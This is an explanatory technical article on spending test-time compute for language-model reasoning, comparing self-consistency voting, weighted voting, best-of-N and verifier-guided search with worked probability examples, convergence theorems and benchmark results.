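# Self-consistency and verifier-guided tree search: how accuracy grows with test-time compute

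## Two ways to spend compute on reasoning paths

Spending more computation on each question can improve a large language model's answers without further training. Researchers call this computation test-time or inference-time compute. The simplest way to use it is to have the model attempt the same problem many times. Self-consistency generates complete attempts independently and returns the most common answer. Verifier-guided tree search uses a second model to grade unfinished attempts and spends compute on the ones with good grades.

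### Paths, greedy decoding and temperature

A reasoning path is one step-by-step solution that a model writes, ending in a final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, give the example of a baker who makes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. In one path, the model works out that eight dozen cookies make 96, so each person gets 6. In another, it might count only one dozen per batch, get 48 cookies and answer 3. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write a path as a pair $(r_i, a_i)$, where $r_i$ is the reasoning text and $a_i$ is the answer that a small parser extracts from the last sentence. Only the answer is graded, but writing out the reasoning affects accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model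 to give the answer without any steps before it, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Choosing tokens at random produces different reasoning paths. At each position the model computes a number $u$, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it yields the same path on every run, and eight runs give no more information than one. The greedy path need not be the most probable path overall. If the most probable first token has probability 0.6 but no token after it exceeds 0.3, the pair has probability at most 0.18, while a first token with probability 0.4 followed by one with probability 0.9 gives 0.36.

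Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is:

$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(u_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

If two tokens have logits 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at temperature $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$, and 62% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. Cobbe and colleagues chose their settings by trial, using 0 for a single sample and 0.7 for a hundred. Raising the temperature further makes the paths more varied, but Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the average path may get worse.

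### Choosing one answer from eight paths

Majority voting, the selection rule in self-consistency, counts final answers and ignores how each path got there. Over $m$ paths it returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

the answer $a$ with the most paths behind it. The name is a little misleading, since the winner needs only more votes than any rival and can have far fewer than half. This makes a real difference in practice. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) analyzes a log of 256 attempts by a one-billion-parameter Llama model at each of 500 competition problems, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) attributes half of the accuracy of voting to problems that the model solved less than half the time. Its wrong attempts were scattered over many answers, and the right one came out on top.

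The other two rules need a verifier, a model that reads the problem and a full or partial solution and returns a score, often an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The verifier is trained on solutions labeled right or wrong. A process reward model, or PRM, is a verifier that scores every step, not only the end. Best-of-N samples N paths and returns the answer from the highest-scoring one. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the paths that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

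Suppose a model writes eight paths for one problem and they end in three different answers.

| Final answer | Number of paths | Verifier scores | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 12, weighted voting returns 15, and best-of-N returns 20. The table doesn't show which answer is right. Majority voting fails if 12 is a mistake this model tends to make. Best-of-N fails if the path ending in 20 is wrong but has features that the verifier scores too highly. That risk grows with N, because a larger sample is more likely to include such a path. Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to 400 paths per problem and then fell.

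Under weighted voting, an answer needs some agreement and some score to win. The rule has to sum the scores, because if it averaged them, the lone path to 20 would win again. When Wang and colleagues tried averaging, with the model's own length-adjusted probabilities as weights, accuracy on grade-school problems was 22.1%, against 74.4% for a plain vote. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a vote among only the paths that the verifier ranks highest. On the eight paths above, a vote among the top three (0.9, 0.7 and 0.6) gives 15.

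Researchers disagree about how much weighted voting helps. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used it instead of ordinary best-of-N throughout their experiments. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried it with a strong PRM and saw no noticeable improvement. Results labeled "best-of-N" may therefore come from weighted voting in some papers.

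### Coverage

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled path reaches the correct answer. The problem above counts as covered if the correct answer is 15, even if the selection rule returns a different answer. If the correct answer is 18, no selection rule can return it, because no sampled path reached it. Coverage is therefore the highest accuracy that any method can achieve by picking from a given set of paths, and a perfect verifier would achieve it.

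Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct path, limits how accurate selection can be, and it can be very high. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 paths per problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 paths, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of their best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Coverage turns directly into accuracy for computer programs and formal proofs, where a test suite or a proof checker can examine every attempt, but not for word problems that have only a final answer.

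For one problem the arithmetic is simple. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for $K$ independent samples when each is correct with probability $a$:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-a)^K$$

With $a = 3/8$ and $K = 8$ this is 97.7%. With $a$ at only 1%, a hundred samples still find the right answer 63% of the time, although voting would have almost no hope of picking it out unless the wrong answers were extremely scattered. Brown and colleagues avoid drawing a fresh batch for each sample size by asking how often a random subset of $k$ from the $N$ paths they already have would contain one of the $C$ correct ones:

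$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

For the eight paths above, three of them correct, a random pair includes a correct path with probability $1 - 10/28$, or 64%.

More varied reasoning paths raise coverage, the share of problems that at least one path solves, but may make voting less accurate. *Self-Repulsive Sampling* tests a method for making a model's samples differ more from each other. On grade-school problems, in one of its settings, the share of problems that no sample solved fell from 13.0% to 6.7%, but the share that every sample solved also fell, from 55.5% to 41.3%. When some samples miss a problem that all of them previously solved, the vote can pick a wrong answer.

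Coverage can also be misleading at very large sample counts, because it depends only on the final answer, and a path can reach the right number by bad reasoning or by luck. Brown and colleagues report that coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000 on competition mathematics. Sound derivations are unlikely to account for all of that increase.

### Moving compute between partial paths

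Majority voting, weighted voting and best-of-N all use their compute budget to generate complete paths independently, and they select an answer only after all the paths are finished. If all four paths to 12 misread the problem in their first line, voting still generates each one to the end and counts its answer.

Guided search scores solutions before they are finished. In the beam search that Snell and colleagues ran, with a budget of eight and a beam width of four, the model writes eight candidate first steps and a PRM scores them. The search keeps the best two, has the model write four continuations of each, scores the eight results, and repeats until the solutions end. If the verifier gives the misreading a low score, the search spends compute on better beginnings instead of finishing those four paths. Monte Carlo tree search has the same aim but grows its tree one visit at a time, using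 the results of earlier visits to decide where to go next.

A selection rule chooses among paths the model has already written, while guided search changes which paths it writes. Guided search can raise coverage by steering the model toward solutions it would seldom write unaided, but it can also lower coverage. If the two beginnings kept after the first round are both wrong, the model never writes the correct path, and no vote at the end can recover it. Eight independent samples avoid this risk because a low score can't eliminate a path until all eight are finished.

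### What a sample costs

Papers usually plot accuracy against the number of samples, but a sample can represent different amounts of work. For independent sampling, one sample is one complete path. Snell and colleagues also count one beam as one sample, which is fair if only generated tokens are counted. If a solution takes ten steps of 30 tokens, eight independent paths take 2,400 tokens. Beam search with eight candidates per round also generates 80 steps, or 2,400 tokens, but it discards six candidates after each of the first nine rounds, 54 steps in all. Its eight final solutions descend from two survivors, so within each group of four they differ only in the last step. They therefore provide much less independent evidence than eight separate paths.

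This count leaves out the verifier's compute. Majority voting uses no verifier, and best-of-N can score a finished solution in one pass, as Lightman and colleagues do, even when it scores every step. Beam search must run the verifier after every round. If the verifier rereads each partial solution from the beginning, it processes 13,200 tokens in the example, against 2,400 for scoring the finished paths once. A system can avoid most of this repetition with prefix caching, described by Xiao and Zhu, which stores the computation for a shared beginning.

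Some searches also generate text only to judge other text. Lookahead search, a variant that Snell and colleagues tested, generates up to $k$ further steps before it scores a candidate. They count this as $N \times (k+1)$ samples, which is 32 for eight beams and three steps of lookahead. In Monte Carlo tree search, a rollout continues a partial solution in order to judge it. A rollout may be nearly a whole path or only its last line, so sixteen rollouts and sixteen samples don't use the same amount of compute.

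Researchers state budgets in several units:

- Samples are easy to count, but they hide the length of the paths and the work of the verifier.
- Tokens capture length. They treat a token from a small model and a token from a large one as equal.
- FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, correct for model size. Brown and colleagues estimate the cost per token as $2 \times (\text{parameters} + 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{token dimension} \times \text{context length})$, and count the prompt once however many paths follow it. At a context of 1,000 tokens this gives about 16.5 billion operations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and almost nine times as many for the 70-billion one.
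- Time depends on the hardware and on waiting. Independent paths can run side by side in one large batch, while a beam search stops at each step until every candidate and its score are ready.
- Money follows the prices of the day.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on whether compute is measured in samples or FLOPs. Brown and colleagues found that the small Llama model got higher coverage on mathematics than the large one at equal FLOPs, though the large one does better with the same number of samples. They also call FLOPs a crude measure, because repeated sampling makes better use of batching than single attempts do.

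### The benchmarks

Research in this area repeatedly uses four sets of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, 5,000 of them for testing, in five levels of difficulty. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 of those test problems. Lightman and colleagues held them out and moved the other 4,500 into their training data. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong US high-school students, with fifteen problems per paper and whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

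When MATH appeared, the best model solved 6.9% of it, and Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%. Today's reasoning models are close to perfect on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put the top models on MATH-500 between 98.2% and 99.2%, a spread of five problems, which is within the uncertainty of the test. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. (A method saturates in a different sense, when more compute adds almost no accuracy.) *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. Some developers no longer publish these scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models reported without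 a MATH-500 result.

Small models still have room to improve their coverage on AIME. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) tested three Qwen models with 4 or 7 billion parameters, each producing a population of paths per problem. Coverage was 94 to 95% on GSM8K, 81 to 87% on MATH-500 and 14 to 22% on AIME.

Most curves of accuracy against test-time compute come from GSM8K, MATH and MATH-500, and from older or smaller models that still got many of the problems wrong. Researchers sometimes picked the models for that reason. Snell and colleagues chose a version of Google's PaLM 2 partly because its performance on MATH was well above zero but not yet saturated. Voting or search can improve accuracy very little when a model already solves 99% of a benchmark, so these curves describe models tested on problems near the limit of their ability.

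## What theory says about voting as samples grow

Voting over more paths makes the right answer more likely on some problems and less likely on others, depending on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and each path independently reaches the right one with probability 0.6. A majority vote among three paths is right when at least two of them are, which has probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$. The probability rises to 0.683 with five paths and about 0.98 with 101.

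The gains shrink because extra votes matter only in close contests. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact change in accuracy when the number of votes grows from $2n+1$ to $2n+3$:

$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[q(1-q)]^{n+1}\,(2q-1)$$

The probability that a single path is right is $q$. Two new votes can change the winner only if it led by one vote. With $q = 0.6$, going from three paths to five changes the majority from wrong to right in 10.4% of cases and from right to wrong in 6.9%, so accuracy rises by 3.5 points. Adding one vote to an odd number does not change expected accuracy if a coin toss settles ties.

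The factor $2q-1$ is negative when $q$ is below one half. With $q = 0.4$, accuracy falls from 0.4 to 0.352 to 0.317 and tends to zero, losing at each step exactly what the other problem gained. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of problem has an average accuracy of 0.5 at every budget, although voting pushes half of the problems towards certain success and half towards certain failure. Liu proves that such mirrored pairs can't be detected from a voting curve at any budget, so the curve alone can't show how many there are.

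Average accuracy over a mixture of problems can also rise and then fall. In one of Liu's examples, 60% of the problems have $q = 0.8$ and 40% have $q = 0.3$. By the formula, average accuracy rises from 60.0% with one vote to 63.0% with five, then falls back towards 60%. The problems at 0.8 make most of their gains early because 0.8 is far from one half, while the problems at 0.3, which is closer to one half, keep losing accuracy after those gains have run out.

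### Many possible answers

Mathematics problems usually have many possible wrong answers, so voting can converge on the right answer even when its probability is below one half. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. With random tie-breaking, accuracy is 0.4 with one path, 0.472 with three and 0.596 with five, and it tends to 1 as the number of paths grows. If a single wrong answer had the whole remaining probability of 0.6, accuracy would tend to zero, although single-path accuracy and coverage would be the same. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?* that a log recording only whether each response was correct is generally not enough to work out how well voting would have done, because that depends on which wrong responses agree with each other.

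In the log that *When More Sampling Hurts* analyzes, more than half of the small Llama model's samples are correct on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer is the most common one on 45% of them.

Voting accuracy can also fall while coverage rises on the same problem. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.5, and various other answers share the remaining 0.2. Coverage after $n$ paths is $1 - 0.7^n$, which is 97% at ten paths and tends to 1. But the vote converges to the wrong answer. By a bound in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026), the chance that the vote returns the right answer is below 8% at 100 paths and below 0.6% at 200.

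### The limit of plain voting

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, state the general result as a theorem. For a problem $x$, let $P(y \mid x)$ be the total probability of all reasoning paths that end in answer $y$. On a benchmark of $m$ problems with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the accuracy of majority voting over $n$ independent paths converges to

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_i = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x_i)\,\right],$$

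the share of problems whose most likely answer is correct. The expected distance from this limit shrinks exponentially, at a rate written $O(c^{-n})$ for some constant $c > 1$. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, had made the first half of the argument from the law of large numbers: with enough samples, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability, so the answer with the highest probability wins.

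The exponential rate follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms falls far from its expected value. Let $\delta$ be the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. Each path changes the most likely answer's lead over a given rival by 1, 0 or −1, and the average change is at least $\delta$. The probability that the rival has caught up after $n$ paths is therefore at most $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. Adding this bound over all rivals limits the probability that the vote returns anything but the most likely answer. The result holds whether that answer is right or wrong, so on problems where it is wrong, accuracy falls toward zero as $n$ grows.

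This bound greatly overestimates how many samples a system needs. Wu and colleagues count every string up to a maximum length as a possible rival to the right answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of up to ten tokens, that is about $10^{45}$ rivals, and for a gap of 0.3 the bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about 2,300 samples. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) counts only the answers that the model can give. The problem with six wrong answers then has six rivals, and the bound guarantees that the right answer wins at least 37% of the time with 50 samples.

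Li and Long get much closer by using the two probabilities separately instead of only their difference. If the model can give $k$ different answers and the top two have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that the vote misses the most likely answer is at most

$$(k-1)\left[1-\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2\right]^n.$$

In the same example this guarantees 97% at 50 paths. *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) had already derived a bound for classifiers with the same difference of square roots. The square roots account for the extra noise when two competing answers both collect many votes. A problem split 0.65 to 0.35 has the same gap of 0.3 as one with the right answer at 0.4 and six wrong answers at 0.1, but its error bound shrinks less than half as fast per sample. Voting therefore works better when mistakes are scattered, because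 the right answer can win with a smaller share of the votes and with fewer samples.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many samples, which researchers can estimate from a finite number. *Best-of-∞* (2025) plots the voting accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on four datasets, along with an estimate of each curve's limit.

### Ties and near-ties

The theorem requires a single most likely answer. If the right answer and one wrong answer are tied for most likely, each wins half the time by symmetry, however many paths the model samples. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists three limits for the vote's accuracy when a right answer has one rival: 1 if the right answer is more probable, 0 if it is less probable, and one half if the two are equally probable. In the equal case, the vote on a single problem never settles, because the lead keeps switching between the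 two answers as samples arrive.

Exact ties are presumably rare, but near-ties take many samples to resolve. After $n$ paths, the expected lead of the most likely answer is $n\delta$, while the random variation in that lead grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The vote becomes reliable once $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$ is large enough, so the number of samples needed grows with $1/\delta^2$. With two answers split 0.6 to 0.4, the vote needs about 65 paths to return the more likely one 95% of the time. With a split of 0.51 to 0.49, the gap $\delta$ is a tenth as large and the vote needs about 6,800.

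Two other papers arrive at the same inverse-square relation. The guarantee in *Debate or Vote* (2025), a study of groups of model agents, holds only when the number of votes exceeds the number of possible answers divided by $\delta^2$. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a lead in vote share must be before one can trust it at the 95% level. The threshold is $1.16/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples, or 18 percentage points with 40 samples. This is somewhat lenient because they treat the two vote counts as independent, although a vote for one answer is a vote lost to the other. When two answers take nearly all the votes, the constant should be about 1.64, which raises the threshold to 26 points.

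*When More Sampling Hurts* offers a simpler rule, that the vote stabilizes once the number of samples is on the order of $1/\sum_a P(a)^2$, the effective number of answers. The rule fails for near-ties such as the 0.51 to 0.49 split, where the effective number of answers is about two but two samples are too few to stabilize the vote.

These rates also show where extra paths are wasted. A problem with a large gap settles within a few votes, so Li, Yuan and colleagues sample in small windows and stop when all the answers in a window agree. Any answer other than the most likely one has probability at most one half, so it fills a window of eight at most 0.4% of the time. Li and Long work out how to divide samples across a benchmark when the average number per problem is fixed. The best plan gives the most samples to problems where the right answer leads narrowly, and few to problems that are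 already decided or where a wrong answer leads. Votes alone can't show whether a narrow leader is right, so a system without labels can only partly follow this plan.

### A benchmark with a spread of difficulties

Real curves of voting accuracy usually rise quickly and then flatten. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, explain this shape with a simple model. Each problem has its own probability $q$ of a right answer, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on each problem tends to 0 or 1, quickly when $q$ is extreme and slowly when it is near one half. Averaged over all problems, accuracy follows a smooth curve that levels off between 0 and 1.

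With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$, the average $q$ is 0.6. If each problem has two possible answers, voting accuracy approaches 68.75% as $n$ grows, because that is the share of problems with $q$ above one half. Coverage for a benchmark is the average of $1-(1-q)^n$ over its problems, which here equals $1 - 24/[(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)]$.

| Paths | Voting accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
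| 5 | 64.3% | 95.2% |
| 9 | 65.7% | 98.6% |
| 21 | 67.2% | 99.8% |
| 101 | 68.4% | 99.998% |
| Limit | 68.75% | 100% |

Half of the total gain from voting arrives by the fifth path. The remaining distance then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, much more slowly than the exponential rate in the theorem. The two results are compatible because the theorem's rate is set by the smallest gap in a fixed list of problems. If that gap is 0.02, the bound halves only about every 3,500 samples. The beta distribution includes problems with gaps arbitrarily close to zero, so some problems remain undecided at any number of samples. If measured accuracy is still rising slowly after dozens of samples, voting may be settling the near-ties.

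Coverage also grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests. If every problem had $q = 0.6$, five paths would cover 99.0% of them, compared with 95.2% in the table. The difference arises because hard problems take many more attempts than easy ones save. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that under the beta model the uncovered share falls as a power law, $n^{-\alpha}$, although the chance that any given problem remains uncovered falls exponentially. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a power law from a beta distribution of failure probabilities. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the power law appears if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero.

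The two-answer beta model doesn't fully describe voting on mathematics benchmarks. Liu's results imply that its voting curve can only rise throughout (when $\alpha > \beta$), fall throughout or stay flat. The model therefore predicts that voting hurts whenever average single-path accuracy is below one half. This prediction fails for the small Llama model, whose single-path accuracy was about 27% and whose voting accuracy reached 45%.

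Allowing more than two answers fixes the second fault. Wang, Jain and colleagues replace the beta distribution with the Dirichlet distribution, its version for many answers, and simulate problems with three possible answers. When the parameters are 5 for the right answer and 3 for each wrong one, a single path is right 45% of the time, and voting accuracy approaches about 65% as samples grow. When the right answer's parameter is 1 instead, accuracy falls from 14% for a single path to about 5% in the limit.

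### Independent samples still saturate

Voting accuracy levels off below 100% even when the paths are fully independent, as every calculation so far has assumed. Independence lets the random errors of individual paths average out, but all the paths come from the same model, so the errors it tends to make remain. If the model's most common reading of a problem is wrong, a vote over enough paths will almost certainly return the wrong answer.

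Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions, may encourage the confusion. Under the theorem, the majority of a large jury is almost certain to be right if the jurors are independent and each is right more than half the time. For voting over samples, this condition has to hold on each problem separately, so a benchmark average above one half isn't enough. In the beta example, the average is 0.6, but on 31% of the problems each sample is more likely to be wrong than right.

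*When More Sampling Hurts* tests whether attempts are independent, using five separate sampling sessions on the same 500 problems. After accounting for each problem's difficulty, the correlation between attempts in a session is about 0.0007, effectively zero, but voting accuracy still levels off at 45%.

### Weighted voting and the better-than-random verifier

The second theorem of Wu and colleagues covers weighted voting. As samples grow, the average score that an answer collects per path approaches

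$$P(y \mid x) \times s(y),$$

where $s(y)$ is the mean score of the paths that end in $y$. The answer with the largest product wins, and the accuracy of weighted voting converges, again exponentially, to the share of problems on which that answer is correct. A verifier can therefore raise the limit. In the example where the right answer has probability 0.3 and a wrong one 0.5, plain voting tends to zero, but mean scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give products of 0.27 and 0.25, and the right answer wins. With a perfect verifier, which gives 1 to correct paths and 0 to all others, weighted voting has the same limit as coverage.

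Wu and colleagues remark informally that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting if the verifier is "better than random", meaning that it gives correct solutions higher scores on average, but this is not always true. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.45 and mean score 0.6, and a wrong answer has probability 0.40 and mean score 0.8. Plain voting tends to the right answer, but weighted voting tends to the wrong one because its product of probability and mean score is larger (0.32 against 0.27).

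A verifier can be very good on average and still have problems like this one. For example, a benchmark could have 100 problems, ten of them like the one just described, with their remaining paths scattered over other answers that score 0.3. On the other ninety, the right answer has probability 0.8 and mean score 0.9, and the only wrong answer has probability 0.2 and mean score 0.3. Over the whole benchmark, correct paths average 0.88 and incorrect ones 0.39. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of plain voting approaches 100% and that of weighted voting approaches 90%.

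Weighting votes by verifier score can't turn a right result into a wrong one if, on each individual problem, the right answer's mean score is at least as high as every wrong answer's. For weighting to fix a problem that plain voting gets wrong, the right answer's mean score must exceed the wrong answer's by a larger factor than the wrong answer's probability exceeds the right one's. For example, a wrong answer that is ten times as likely as the right one still wins if the verifier scores the right one only five times as high.

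Weighted voting consistently beat plain voting in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so the remark may well hold for the models they tested, but it doesn't hold for every source of scores. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, weighted votes by various signals of a model's confidence, and none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat plain voting after statistical correction.

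### What could move the limit

Because the limit depends on $P(y \mid x) \times s(y)$, raising it requires changing the answers' probabilities or their weights, and drawing more samples changes neither.

Temperature changes the probability of each answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that as they raised it, the accuracy of single paths fell while the accuracy of a fully converged vote rose, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0. With fewer samples the best temperature was lower, as the inverse-square relation would suggest if higher temperatures narrow the gaps between answers. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that more variety improves the voting limit on a problem only if the right answer overtakes all its rivals.

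Guided search can change the probabilities too, because it changes which beginnings the model continues. In the earlier problem with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, suppose that half of all first steps misread the question and always lead to the common wrong answer. The other half read it correctly and lead to the right answer 60% of the time, with their mistakes scattered. If a search continues each correct reading five times as often as each misreading, five-sixths of the finished paths start from a correct reading. The right answer then has probability 0.5 and the common wrong one 0.17, so the accuracy that voting approaches as samples grow rises from 0 to 1. Any ratio above five to three is enough. A search whose verifier scores misreadings higher has the opposite effect, and it can cause voting to fail on problems that plain voting would have solved.

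Weighted voting on finished paths with the same five-to-one preference would pick the same winner in the limit, since $0.3 \times 5$ exceeds $0.5 \times 1$. But search generates fewer misread paths, which widens the gap between the answers, so the vote settles with fewer samples. Search can also apply the verifier again at each later step, which compounds small advantages and any systematic errors in the scores.

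Wu and colleagues suggest this explanation for why their tree search levelled off at a higher accuracy than independent sampling on MATH. They propose that drawing paths from the search amounts to sampling from a model that gives more probability to correct answers, but they leave the formal analysis to future work. Their theorems assume independent samples, and paths from one search tree aren't independent because they share their opening steps. The theorems would apply to a vote among many separate searches, each contributing one answer.

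## Measured voting curves and the problems where voting fails

Measured voting curves rise quickly over the first few samples and then flatten, as the convergence theorem predicts. Most published curves average over a whole benchmark, but in 2026 several researchers looked at individual problems and found that voting often makes the answer worse.

### The first curves

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on four language models in 2022, one of them in two versions. Their GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples. For each problem, they sampled 40 reasoning paths and took the most common final answer, and they averaged accuracy over ten such runs. The baseline was the model's greedy path.

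| Model | Greedy path | Vote over 40 paths | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001), 175 billion | 14.6% | 23.4% | 8.8 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002), 175 billion | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |

The stronger models gained more points. When a model solves only 4% of grade-school problems, the right answer is rarely its most common one. Gains shrink again when accuracy is already high, because few errors remain. On MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, PaLM's accuracy rose only from 94.7% to 99.3%.

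Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of votes over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 paths. Accuracy was still rising at 40, but most of the gain came early, and they recommended starting with 5 or 10.

The gain from voting looks larger when measured against one random sample than against greedy decoding, and papers differ in which baseline they use. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, UL2 was right 23.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 19.7% with a single sampled path. Voting over five samples raised accuracy to 24.9%, and over ten to 25.3%. Random sampling lowers accuracy, and most of the gain from the first few votes makes up for that loss.

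Voting depends on varied reasoning. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the examples in the prompt 40 times, decoded greedily each time and took a vote, LaMDA reached 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% when they voted over sampled answers. When LaMDA wrote bare equations instead of sentences, voting raised its accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.5%. They suggested that short equations leave less room for the reasoning paths to differ.

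"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" found that winning answers on GSM8K were more often correct when a larger share of the sampled paths agreed on them, and proposed using that share as a measure of the model's confidence. The share is a much less reliable measure on harder questions.

### Longer curves and early stopping

Li, Yuan and colleagues extended the measurements to 64 samples per problem on MATH, with three models.

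| Samples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy path | 50.44% | 35.53% | 5.09% |
| 16 | 58.92% | 47.34% | 7.10% |
| 24 | 59.40% | 48.48% | 7.28% |
| 32 | 59.77% | 49.02% | 7.40% |
| 40 | 59.95% | 49.40% | 7.45% |
| 48 | 60.07% | 49.65% | 7.54% |
| 64 | 60.31% | 49.96% | 7.70% |

Voting over 16 samples raises GPT-4's accuracy 8.5 points above greedy decoding, and the next 48 samples add 1.4 points. This slowdown resembles the beta model of the previous section, in which the distance to the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. If GPT-4's accuracy is $L - c/n$, its values at 16 and 32 samples give $L = 60.6$ and $c = 27$. The formula predicts 60.05% at 48 samples and 60.2% at 64, close to the measured 60.07% and 60.31%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a limit of 50.7% and fits its other points about as well. If the pattern continued, unlimited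 samples would add less than one point to either model's accuracy at 64 samples.

The cost keeps growing in proportion to the number of samples. Li, Yuan and colleagues estimated that running GPT-4 on all of MATH with 64 samples per problem cost about $2,000. Their early-stopping rule, which ends sampling once all the answers in a small window agree, cut the number of samples with almost no change in accuracy. With this rule, GPT-4 used 8.0 of a possible 40 samples per problem on GSM8K and 42.4 of 64 on MATH. The rule saves little for weak models because their answers agree less often. Llama-2 7B used 62.5 of 64 samples on MATH.

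Early stopping also improves accuracy slightly for the same average number of samples, because it uses more of them on problems where answers disagree. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, it reached 85.67% with an average of 14.65 samples, while plain voting reached 84.82% with the same average. Early stopping can't raise the maximum accuracy that voting reaches, however, because it is designed to return the same answer as the full vote.

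### How much the temperature matters

Li, Zhang and colleagues, who found that higher temperatures raise the limit of voting, also tested ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH. With ten samples, accuracy averaged 31.4% across the temperatures and reached 36.1% at the best one. With 40 samples, the average was 36.5% and the best 40.8%. Picking the best temperature therefore raised average accuracy about as much as drawing four times as many samples.

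The effect was much smaller for a stronger model on easier problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 90.8% on GSM8K with ten samples, and its best temperature gave 91.9%. Wang and colleagues had also found that PaLM's voting accuracy on GSM8K changed little with the sampling settings.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting the temperature during sampling. Their method draws five samples and compares the leading answer's margin over the runner-up with the threshold of $1.16/\sqrt{N}$. If the margin is clearly below the threshold, the method lowers the temperature by 0.1, which concentrates the votes. If the margin is clearly above, it raises the temperature by 0.1 to look for a better answer distribution. It adjusts the temperature again halfway through the budget.

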